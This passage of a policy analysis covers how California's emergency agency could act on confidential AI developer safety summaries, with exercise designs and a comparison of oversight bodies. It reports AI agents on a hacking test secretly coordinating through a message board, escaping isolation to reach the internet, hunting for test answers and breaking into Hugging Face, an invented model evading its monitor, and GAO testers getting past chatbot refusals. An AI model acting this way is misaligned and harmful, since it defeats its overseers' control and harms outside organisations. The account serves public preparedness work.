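The easiest gap to fix is the lack of a phone number for each developer. Corvane's useful summary included one, but only a few analysts can open that file. The California State Warning Center, which handles alerts for Cal OES, also needs the numbers, though not the rest of the summaries. Someone should call each number twice a year, at night, to check who answers. The list would be short enough for the center to call every developer in well under an hour, which matters because nobody may know at first whose model is responsible for an incident.

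Cal OES also needs an agreed way to ask a developer to stop a model and preserve its logs, the records of what the model did. The state cannot yet order a shutdown, but a duty officer can request one. Logs matter because an intrusion may be old by the time anyone finds it. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed in September 2026, Newsom wrote that AI agents had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". If a developer deletes its logs after 60 days, nobody can use them to trace which machines an agent entered four months ago.

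The two requests can conflict, because immediately stopping a model limits the damage but may also destroy information about what it was doing and where else it had gone. Cal OES and each developer could agree in advance that the developer will save the running copies first if this takes less than, say, five minutes, and otherwise stop them at once, so that a duty officer does not have to work this out during an emergency. They should also discuss what else would stop working. Shutting down an unreleased model mainly affects the developer, while shutting down a public one could disrupt a hospital that uses it.

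The state would also need technical advice within hours on whether the attack is likely to resume, what the model might try next, and which other systems share the same weakness. The developer can answer these questions best, but it also has the strongest reason to play down the problem. Cal OES could pay outside experts to take turns being on call. Keeping one expert on standby at an assumed $500 a day would cost $182,500 a year, about 30 percent of what the governor requested for the two SB 53 positions. Asking a university or an evaluation group to name an emergency contact would be cheaper, but an unpaid volunteer may be hard to reach.

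Finally, the state needs a reliable way to warn utilities, and some existing ones are disappearing. For more than two decades, the federally funded Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center gave thousands of state and local governments free monitoring and news of cyber threats. According to the governor's August announcement, federal funding ended in late 2025 and the center is moving to paid services, which small districts may not be able to afford. The president's 2027 budget proposal would also cut the federal cybersecurity agency by about 30 percent.

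A warning also has to be useful before a fix exists. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. The maker of a controller with such a flaw would have no repair ready, so the warning should include a step the utility can take without one, such as disconnecting the controller from outside networks.

### State programs that could fill the gaps

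In August, Newsom told state agencies to set up an AI Cyber Defense Program inside the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The program will use AI to find weaknesses in networks, strengthen the networks and respond to attacks. It is also meant to give local governments and infrastructure operators better access to advanced defenses. Every state agency must appoint an AI cybersecurity officer, which would give Cal OES a named person to call at the departments of water resources and public health. In the announcement, Cal OES director Caroline Thomas Jacobs said cyberattacks can disrupt water, power, transportation and emergency communications.

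This program is well suited to warning utilities. However, the governor's announcement describes SB 53 as a law about public safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers, and does not mention the confidential summaries. Cal OES should make sure that someone on the program's staff is among the few people who can read the summaries.

A 2025 law, AB 979, also requires the center to write an AI cybersecurity playbook to help AI companies and others share information about threats. The playbook could include the phone numbers, the wording of requests to shut down a model or preserve logs, and a form for warnings. The state would then have one procedure, rather than separate contact lists from the playbook's writers and the SB 53 analysts that would soon differ.

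A third instrument is Cal OES's duty under Government Code section 11549.65 to analyze threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure. According to the text on Public.Law, the analysis may include recommended actions for private companies, state agencies and the Legislature, and Cal OES must send legislators a high-level summary of it every year. This lets Cal OES tell the Legislature about risks that have not yet led to an incident, which its annual report on SB 53 incidents will not cover. Officials could combine what several developers reported with public information and recommend, for example, that every large utility practice running its pumps by hand. The law requires the analysis only "as appropriate", so the agency could do very little.

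All three instruments mainly concern computer systems and infrastructure. None of them would prepare a hospital for sixty poisoned patients, even though the governor's September order also refers to apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons. To plan for that scenario, Cal OES would have to work with the state health department and its laboratories, starting from the general emergency plan.

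### What GAO's tests prompted for first responders

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how federal investigators posed as ordinary users in spring 2026 and tried to get attack plans from the four most widely used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two platforms produced plans for a car bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two produced plans for attacking electrical substations, one with a drone and one with firearms. The investigators needed less than 12 hours on each platform. All four platforms initially refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques.

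GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts, and concluded that they were feasible. However, one plan put roads in the wrong place and another ignored high walls that would have hidden the targets, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the report, plans a hearing on AI risks in January.

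When GAO released the report on November 18, Carey's *GAO* (2026), on the trade site FireRescue1, presented it as a question of what fire and ambulance crews should train for. Firehouse's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* similarly urges crews to practice with Mark 1 kits, which are injectors containing an antidote to nerve agents, because AI is reducing the expertise needed to make chemical and biological weapons. It also advises departments to prepare for false information reaching the public and their own staff.

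These are reasonable suggestions, but they concern skills that crews needed before chatbots existed. Paramedics treat a bombing victim the same way whether the bomber used a chatbot or a library. GAO points out that the information in the plans was not new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. The shorter planning time matters more to the police, because it may give them fewer chances to notice an attacker. Fire departments may see more attacks, or attacks by less skilled people, but GAO did not test whether either is likely.

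GAO's report described the type of target, the method and the damage each attacker intended, but withheld the operational details. A county planner can still turn it into an exercise for the county's hospitals and electric utility without asking anyone's permission, which would be difficult with a confidential summary. Cal OES could write its own warnings in a similar style.

The tests also show how much an internal-use summary would leave out, since the risk that GAO documented comes from members of the public using released models. SB 53 also doesn't list ordinary explosives among the weapons it covers, so a developer could legally leave the car bomb plans out of its summaries. Cal OES also needs to plan from public reports and police intelligence, or it will be ready only for the dangers that developers are required to assess.

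### From one line to an exercise

Corvane's useful summary contained this line about Model R: "In tests it took over simulated water-pump controllers in 7 of 20 attempts, usually within four hours." A planner could turn that line into an exercise in about a week, with help from a water engineer.

The planner takes the speed of the attack from that line. The summary also gives the six-hour gap between checks of the model's logs, the 30 minutes Corvane needs to stop every copy, and the warning that Corvane cannot remove software left on a utility's machines. The engineer provides the rest, including how many utilities might use the controller and how long their storage tanks would last. All the local figures below are invented.

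The planning scenario begins at 2 a.m. on a weekday in August, when an AI agent leaves the environment where its developer was testing it and attacks three neighboring water utilities, which serve 240,000 people. The utilities' pumps stop at 6 a.m. Their tanks hold 12 hours of water at normal use. The developer's monitor detects the agent's activity at 8 a.m., staff confirm it by 9, and they stop the model at 9:30. Software the agent left behind can still shut down the pumps.

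With this much detail, the planner can work out deadlines. If no one acts, the tanks run dry at 6 p.m. Suppose the counties ask residents to save water *t* hours after the pumps stop, and water use immediately falls by half. The tanks then hold 12 − *t* hours of water at the normal rate, which lasts twice as long, so they run dry

*t* + 2(12 − *t*) = 24 − *t*

hours after the pumps stop. An appeal at 10 a.m., four hours in, keeps the water running until 2 a.m. the next day. Each hour of delay costs an hour of water.

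The utilities can work out how many people they need in the same way. They have 36 pumping stations between them. If one operator can run three stations by hand, they need 12 operators per shift, or 24 a day on 12-hour shifts. Only 15 of their staff have ever run a station by hand. If the tanks run dry, giving everyone a gallon of drinking water a day would take 48 daily trips by a 5,000-gallon truck.

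| Task | Who | Deadline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the failure to the State Warning Center | Utility managers | 6:30 a.m. | Managers usually treat a stopped pump as a breakdown and call a contractor |
| Start running the pumps by hand | Utility operators | 7 a.m. | Nine operators short |
| Call every AI developer's duty officer, ask whether its model is involved, and request shutdown and logs | State Warning Center | 7 a.m. | The center has no numbers |
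| Warn other utilities that use the controller | State cybersecurity center | 7:30 a.m. | No list of which utilities use it |
| Ask residents to halve their water use | County emergency managers | 10 a.m. | No agreed wording, and three counties might give different advice |
| Have drinking water ready to deliver | Counties and Cal OES regional staff | 6 p.m. | Contracts cover 20 truckloads a day |
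| Check each controller before reconnecting it | Utilities and the manufacturer | Before automatic control resumes | The manufacturer doesn't answer at weekends |

Calling the developers is the step people would be least likely to think of without the summary. If Corvane's duty officer hears from the state at 7 a.m. and staff take the usual hour to confirm the problem, the model stops at 8:30 instead of 9:30. To avoid calling every AI company whenever a pump breaks, the center could wait until two utilities with the same controller report failures within an hour.

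The planner then tests the list with a tabletop exercise. A facilitator announces events in order, and the people who would respond say what they would do, without moving any equipment. The group needs two utility operators, a county emergency manager, a hospital manager, staff from the warning center and the cybersecurity center, and someone to play the developer.

| Minutes | What the facilitator announces | What the group has to settle |
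|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The rules, and the time of day | Who is on duty and who is asleep |
| 10–30 | 6:10 a.m. One utility has lost control of its pumps, and its staff blame a software update | Whom the utility tells, and when it starts running the pumps by hand |
| 30–50 | 6:40 a.m. Two more utilities report the same fault, and a television station is asking about it | Whether anyone connects the failures, and who calls the AI developers and the other utilities |
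| 50–70 | 8 a.m. A developer finds that its model is responsible. Stopping it now would erase the record of which machines it has entered | Whether to stop it immediately or save the record first, and who decides |
| 70–90 | 11 a.m. The pumps restart and then stop again, and 911 is down in one county | How to reach residents, and who checks the controllers |
| 90–120 | The scenario ends | Which tasks nobody took on, who will fix each one, and by what date |

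The script doesn't name Corvane or Model R, and most players don't need to know that a summary prompted the exercise. They might guess if Corvane's duty officer played the developer, so Cal OES could invite a different developer to each exercise, regardless of the scenario.

A two-hour discussion exercise can reveal that nobody has the right phone number, but not whether operators can keep a water system running by hand, so one utility should run its system that way for a full shift. Cal OES should revise the plan within a month, while people remember what went wrong. It should also change the scenario before the next exercise, because a real emergency may differ from the one rehearsed, as it did when firefighters in West, Texas, rehearsed an ammonia leak and then faced an explosion.

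### A test with two teams

Cal OES could find out whether the summaries improve its response by running the same exercise with two teams, only one of which has read them. The other team should spend the same number of hours reading what the developers have published. Otherwise, a better result from the first team might only reflect the extra time it spent thinking about AI.

If the planner builds the exercise from Corvane's summary, the team that has read it will know the answer in advance. Instead, someone who has not seen any summaries should write about six scenarios based on the harms in SB 53, and Cal OES should pick one by lot. Some scenarios will be unrelated to any summary, and if one of those is picked, the team that read the summary may have no advantage. That is a fair result, because a real emergency might not match a summary either.

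The observers who score the teams should not know which team has read the summaries. They should record what the teams do and when, since a team can sound well informed without getting anything done:

- how many minutes pass before the team calls a developer, and whether it asks for the logs;
- how many of the utilities at risk the team warns, and how many others it warns needlessly;
- when it asks the public to act, which the formula above converts into hours of water;
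- how long it spends on a danger that it had read about but that is not part of the scenario.

The last measure tests for a mistake that the drills in West may have encouraged. A team that has read about pump controllers may look for an AI agent when the real problem is a burst pipe. If readers lose more time this way than they gain elsewhere, the summaries are doing harm.

A comparison of one pair of teams is weak evidence, because one team may have a better leader. If the summaries made no difference, teams that read them would still win about half the time. The chance of such teams winning five times out of five would be 1 in 32, about 3 percent, so five clear wins would be good evidence that the summaries help. Cal OES can also swap the teams' roles between exercises, but only if it uses summaries from a different developer or quarter, because a team cannot forget a summary it has read.

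Secrecy limits how many people can take part. Few officials have a need to know the contents, and some of the best players work for utilities. Cal OES could run most rounds with invented summaries like Corvane's, which anyone may read. These rounds would show whether a summary of that quality helps a team, and comparing the useful version with the empty one would show how much the detail matters. A smaller test with real filings, limited to authorized staff, would show whether the developers' real summaries are as good.

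If the two teams do equally well, the summaries may be too vague to help, or the readers may not have understood them. Cal OES may also have already put the important points into its plans and warnings, so that both teams benefit from them. To check for this, Cal OES can give the team that has not read the summaries the plan from before the first summary arrived. If the readers still do no better, the agency should change what it asks developers for or spend fewer hours reading the answers.

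## What to do when a summary is alarming

Suppose Cal OES receives the useful summary from Corvane, the invented developer. Corvane's unreleased model can take over a type of water-pump controller and has twice evaded its monitor, and the company has not retested the fix. No pump has stopped, and Corvane has broken no law. The staff have to decide whether to do anything, and SB 53 gives them no procedure for making that decision.

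### What Cal OES can do now

Cal OES has five steps open to it, which differ mostly in what they cost if the danger turns out not to be real.

| Step | What it would mean for Corvane's summary | When | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Call the duty officer, then ask in writing whether the fix works | The same day | A few hours of staff time |
| Raise readiness | Put an outside expert on call and bring forward the next water exercise | The same week | A few thousand dollars |
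| Warn others | Advise utilities that use the controller to practice running their pumps by hand | Once Corvane has told the manufacturer | Overtime at every utility, and less attention to the next warning |
| Brief the governor | Explain the danger in person and leave no copies | Once Corvane has answered the questions or failed to | Some of the agency's credibility |
| Refer to the Attorney General | Identify a false statement or a broken commitment | Once staff can name the violation | Other developers may write less frankly |

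Staff can ask questions and raise readiness without disclosing anything, so they have little reason to wait. The office that receives the summaries also has links to people it might warn. The Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* lists both the filing rule and the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a threat-sharing network that recently lost its federal funding.

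An agency can refer an alarming summary to the Attorney General, but an honest summary usually gives the Attorney General no grounds to act, because SB 53 doesn't ban dangerous models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

There is one exception, because a large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes. If Corvane promised in its framework to restrict any model that evaded its monitor, and the summary showed 900 engineers still using Model R, the company might be in violation even though the summary was entirely true. Staff should therefore read an alarming summary together with the developer's framework before deciding that the Attorney General can't help.

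Unlike Cal OES, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency under the California Emergency Services Act when people or property are in extreme peril, and then use the state's police power. He could arguably use that power to order a company to stop a model. But it would be hard to describe a test on simulated pump controllers as extreme peril, and the company would probably challenge the order in court.

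### What it cannot do

The Institute for Law & AI also writes that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Cal OES can't inspect Corvane, fine it or order it to stop using Model R.

Cal OES also cannot fill the gap by adopting regulations that widen the definition of a critical safety incident. Section 22757.13, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets it adopt regulations only to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's.

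If Cal OES asked Corvane to shut Model R down, the company could refuse, or it might be unable to comply. According to a July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down a model, which the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have done.

That leaves persuasion, which may work better than it sounds. A company that ignored a written request from the state's emergency agency and then had an accident would be in a very awkward position.

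### The Hugging Face intrusion

California had a case of this kind in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can hack. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet, and it had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have so that the test would show the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

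The problem had started two months earlier, during training. In May, agents that were supposed to work separately began using a service that supplied them with software as a message board, leaving notes there for one another. By May 26, some had used the service to reach the internet. Around then, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access. The leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

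On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI revoked their access, closed the known gaps and resumed the tests on July 7.

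The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. They were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. From July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

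Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21, eight weeks after agents had first reached the internet without permission. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

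The incident injured nobody, and OpenAI said it did not affect customer data. But the company called it a "warning shot", and more cases followed. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations by September 30. It also mentions unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

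### Why the law did not cover it

The state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident. Of the four categories in the enacted law, which the legal database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records, two come close to what happened:

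- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The clause on loss of control describes what happened at OpenAI, except for its last five words. The clause on deception is harder to judge. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception, and a lawyer could argue that agents that secretly coordinated to get around their isolation had deceived OpenAI. The company could reply that the agents exploited software flaws and didn't deceive anyone. Under SB 53, the developer makes this judgment first, because it decides whether to report.

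The Legislature narrowed the definition shortly before it passed the bill, limiting some of the categories to events that result in harm, according to a September 2025 committee analysis from the California Assembly. Senator Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the earlier bill, SB 1047.

### Whether a summary could have given warning

The internal-use summaries are secret, so the public can't know whether OpenAI used one to warn Cal OES about its agents. The public also doesn't know when OpenAI files or whether it had filed anything by July.

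In principle, the summaries should cover this kind of danger. The model was unreleased, the activity took place inside the company, and loss of control is one of the catastrophic risks on SB 53's list. The timing could also have worked. If OpenAI had filed on June 30, Cal OES would have had the summary 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But if it had filed in mid-May and mid-August, the first summary would have come before agents reached the internet and the second a month after the break-in.

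The summary's content is more doubtful. OpenAI would have had to include what one of its teams saw in late May, but the leaders handling the response in July had not grasped its importance. There may also have been no assessment to summarize. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had nothing to send, because an unpublished assessment may exist.

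Suppose OpenAI had written, "In May, some agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission." Cal OES could not have guessed that Hugging Face would be the target, but it could have asked whether the agents could still get out, which outside services they had contacted, and what would make OpenAI stop a test. To answer, someone senior at OpenAI would have had to consider the May observation and the June 27 alert together. That might have been enough to stop the run, but this is speculation. It seems at least as likely that OpenAI would have sent a hurried reply saying its security team was dealing with it.

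### The Attorney General's case

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September. At the end of the month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball reported that it was meant to compel more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Cal OES does not have the power to compel such details.

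On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint calls the incident "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance (AP, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026) and misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices. He also said the company had failed to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents. OpenAI can contest all of this in court.

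The case shows that California can act against an AI company when SB 53's incident rules don't apply. But the subpoena came about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the hack, and the lawsuit 17 weeks after. The Attorney General would have a much weaker case before an incident.

The suit may also change how developers write their summaries. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests, but the Attorney General can still subpoena a company's own copy. If a developer tells Cal OES that a breakout is possible and one then happens, the summary is evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Company lawyers may therefore want vaguer summaries. But a summary that left out a danger the company's staff had already seen would look worse in court than a frank one.

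### Where to set the trigger

Cal OES needs to decide in advance what would prompt each step, because almost any single warning is easy to explain away when it arrives. A lower threshold for acting catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms.

The numbers below are invented to show the size of the trade-off. Six developers filing quarterly would send 240 summaries in ten years. In this example, 12 of those describe a danger that will cause serious harm if nobody acts. Under the low trigger, staff raise an alarm whenever a summary reports any unexpected behavior by a model. Under the high trigger, they raise one only when a model can damage a particular kind of outside system and one of its safeguards has failed. Corvane's summary would set off both triggers.

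| | Low trigger | High trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught, out of 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Real dangers missed | 2 | 7 |
| False alarms, out of 228 harmless summaries | 57 | 7 |
| Alarms per year | about 7 | about 1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 42% |

Moving from the high trigger to the low one adds 55 alarms, of which five are real. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what staff do when an alarm goes off. A step makes sense when

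*p* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *b* is the loss the step would prevent if it is, and *c* is the cost of the step. For the extra alarms, *p* is 1 in 11. A letter of questions that costs $1,000 in staff time is worth sending if it would prevent more than $11,000 of harm when the danger is real. A warning that costs utilities $100,000 in overtime would have to prevent more than $1.1 million.

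Cal OES should therefore ask questions at the low trigger and send warnings only at the high one. If it warned utilities at every alarm under the low trigger, they would get nearly six false warnings a year, and their engineers would soon stop reading them.

OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice on June 27. A hacking test is meant to produce suspicious traffic, so most alerts during one are probably false, and a high threshold for acting is understandable. But pausing a single test run causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, which is a reason to set the threshold low. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

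Late or missing responses should also trigger a call. If a developer that usually answers within a week stops responding to questions about a model, or files late just after a rival discloses a breakout, Cal OES should call its duty officer even if the last summary was reassuring.

### OpenAI's proposal

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin reported that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, and set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

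One objection concerns OpenAI's motives for seeking regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive, who argued that large companies can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI did say that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But if the Legislature applied the new duties only to large frontier developers, every company affected would have revenue above $500 million. The objection would matter more if the duties also covered smaller frontier developers.

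OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is a bigger problem. According to Constantin, it would cover behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its private data. That fits the Hugging Face incident well. It would not clearly fit an agent that stopped a utility's pumps without reading any files, though this would be far more dangerous. It would also leave out the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network in May and June, when stopping them would have been easiest. OpenAI's practice has been broader than its definition. According to Duball, the company also notified outside organizations when its models might have disrupted an online service.

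### The November recommendations

The report that the Governor of California released on November 18 goes further, with recommendations that include reporting more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

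The Hugging Face dates show that a shorter reporting deadline helps only if the definition of a reportable incident includes early signs. Suppose the law had covered breakouts that injure nobody, and OpenAI had treated the June 27 alert as the discovery of one. With a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the intrusion, and with a 48-hour deadline, on June 29, 12 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But if the deadline had run from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, a 48-hour report would have been due on July 22, a day after the public announcement.

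Including early signs would greatly increase the number of reports. If OpenAI had sent Cal OES a report for each of its 100 notices, and staff had spent eight hours on each, those reports would have taken 800 of the roughly 3,500 hours two people can work in a year. Reports written within 48 hours will also contain mistakes, since companies know least at the start. SB 53 already lets a developer amend a report later, so a short first notice followed by a fuller account would answer much of this objection.

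A wider duty can also fail if its terms are vague. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to its AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that uncertainty about the definition may partly explain why OpenAI did not report one incident. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the office. California could reduce this uncertainty by listing the events that must be reported, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline, instead of using a general word like "serious".

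The recommendation that drew the most attention would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Lost Coast Outpost reported that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Newsom also wants the state to require developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut their models down. The report proposes a power to cap AI that designs its own successors.

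A shutdown power would probably have made no difference in July. OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing until after they had broken into Hugging Face, and the state knew even less. The company had not refused to stop them. Any shutdown would also leave stolen copies of the model and planted software in place. A mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on a public model, so the threshold for a shutdown would have to be much higher than for a warning. An agency with two positions for this work would struggle to judge when the evidence met it.

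The power to order a shutdown could still matter in a case like Corvane's. A developer that knows the state can order a shutdown is more likely to agree to a request for one. Requiring companies to demonstrate a shutdown may be even more useful, because they would have to do it before an emergency and officials could check the result without understanding how the model works.

Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law."

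## Which body should receive the summaries

About a week before passing SB 53, the Legislature amended the bill to make Cal OES the recipient of the summaries, so the choice got very little debate. Legislators can reopen it this winter with more examples to compare than they had in 2025, because two other states, the European Union and the federal government have since made their own choices.

### Recipients at the end of 2026

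New York chose a financial regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services. Its amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An office inside the department will administer the law and update its definitions, according to a comparison by the consulting firm KPMG. The department supervises banks and insurers, so its examiners are used to reading confidential files, visiting the companies that wrote them and penalizing those that mislead the state. They are no more expert in AI than the staff of Cal OES, and they don't run emergency responses. The act's duties are close to California's, and the Carnegie Endowment presented the act as an alternative to a patchwork of conflicting state laws.

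Illinois, like California, chose an emergency agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will administer the act, in consultation with the attorney general. From January 2027, a large developer must file a statement of its ownership and designated contacts to operate in the state, according to Thompson Coburn, another law firm. Cal OES has no such contact list. The quarterly summaries and annual outside audits begin in January 2028, and the first annual report is due a year later, according to a brief by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

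The Illinois agency also has specialists, because it absorbed the state's Department of Nuclear Safety in 2003. The staff who monitor the state's 11 reactors work in the same agency as the people who plan evacuations.

The European Union chose a specialist body, the European Commission's AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in 2025, though only some of them work on the most powerful models. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice send the office a report on the risks of each of these models when they put it on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. But the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a model like Corvane's fictional Model R, which only the company's own engineers use, could fall outside it. The AI Office also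 does not plan for emergencies, because that is the job of national governments.

The Commerce Department's testing center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, tests models under voluntary agreements, so companies choose what to share with it. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and now answers informally to a White House office. Many details of the wider federal process also "remain confidential", according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026).

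| Recipient | What it gets | Compulsory from | Power over a developer | Part in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Summaries and incident reports | January 2026 | None of its own; the Attorney General can sue | Leads the state's response |
| New York financial department | Much the same as Cal OES | January 2027 | Can update the law's definitions | None |
| Illinois emergency agency | Contacts first, then summaries | January 2027 and January 2028 | The law carries penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Leads the state's response |
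| EU AI Office | Risk reports on marketed models, serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Can demand evidence, test models and restrict sales | None |
| Federal testing center | Whatever companies agree to share | Never | None | None |

Only Cal OES and the AI Office were receiving compulsory filings at the start of December 2026. The AI Office can demand evidence but has no responders to send to an emergency such as a flooded pumping station, while Cal OES has responders but cannot demand evidence.

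John Bailey, who compared the three state laws for the think tank AEI in October, thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason to require developers to disclose information, but it doesn't determine who should read it.

### Keep them with the emergency agency

The case for Cal OES is that if a summary is meant to help hospitals and utilities prepare, it should go to the agency whose job is to prepare them. No other state agency can find water trucks, call a county emergency manager and request federal disaster money in the same morning. Cal OES also oversees the State Threat Assessment System, as the California Senate Budget Committee notes, through which police agencies share intelligence. A summary of a model's skill with pathogens is more useful to an office that might also hear about someone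 trying to buy pathogens.

According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, there are no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from control should trigger an emergency response. Emergency managers are well placed to set them, since they regularly set similar thresholds for rivers and wildfires.

Cal OES can't tell whether a summary is right. It wouldn't catch one that was confident but mistaken, and the state would base its plans on the mistake. Supporters can answer that the agency doesn't have to certify a model to prepare for it, just as a fire chief can plan for a warehouse fire without being a chemist.

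That answer covers cases where a developer exaggerates a danger, since the state wastes only a few drills, and even those may help in a natural disaster. But if the developer misses a danger or plays it down, the summary gives the state nothing to plan for, and a generalist reader will probably never find out.

### Give them to a specialist AI office

A specialist could find some of those omissions. Someone who has designed hacking tests can tell when one was too easy, and reading every developer's assessments teaches a reviewer what a thorough one looks like. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes going much further, at the federal level. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI, modeled on those for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories, and publish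 them within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies.

California has twice considered creating its own body, in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 and in an earlier version of SB 813.

Cost is a fairly weak objection. Cal OES's two proposed positions would cost $309,000 a year each, so a ten-person office at the same rate would cost about $3.1 million a year. If six developers split the bill, each would pay about $515,000 a year, roughly 0.1% of the minimum revenue that makes a company a large frontier developer. KPMG's comparison of the state laws includes a fee that charges each large developer its share of the state's costs, but SB 53 has no such fee.

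Hiring would be harder because the same companies want the same few specialists. A more serious objection is that the office would be further removed from the people who respond to incidents. EPA is a specialist agency, but West Fertilizer's ammonia plan apparently never got from its files to the fire department. An AI office in Sacramento could fully understand Corvane's summary and still never call a water utility. The law could require the office to pass warnings on, as its supporters would reply, but someone would still have to be ready to receive them.

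### Publish them

If the summaries were published, as an earlier version of SB 53 would have required, the state would not need to choose one body capable of reading them well. Some academics, rival developers and insurers would be better at reading them than any office the state could staff. The drinking-water studies also give some reason to expect that publication would make companies behave better.

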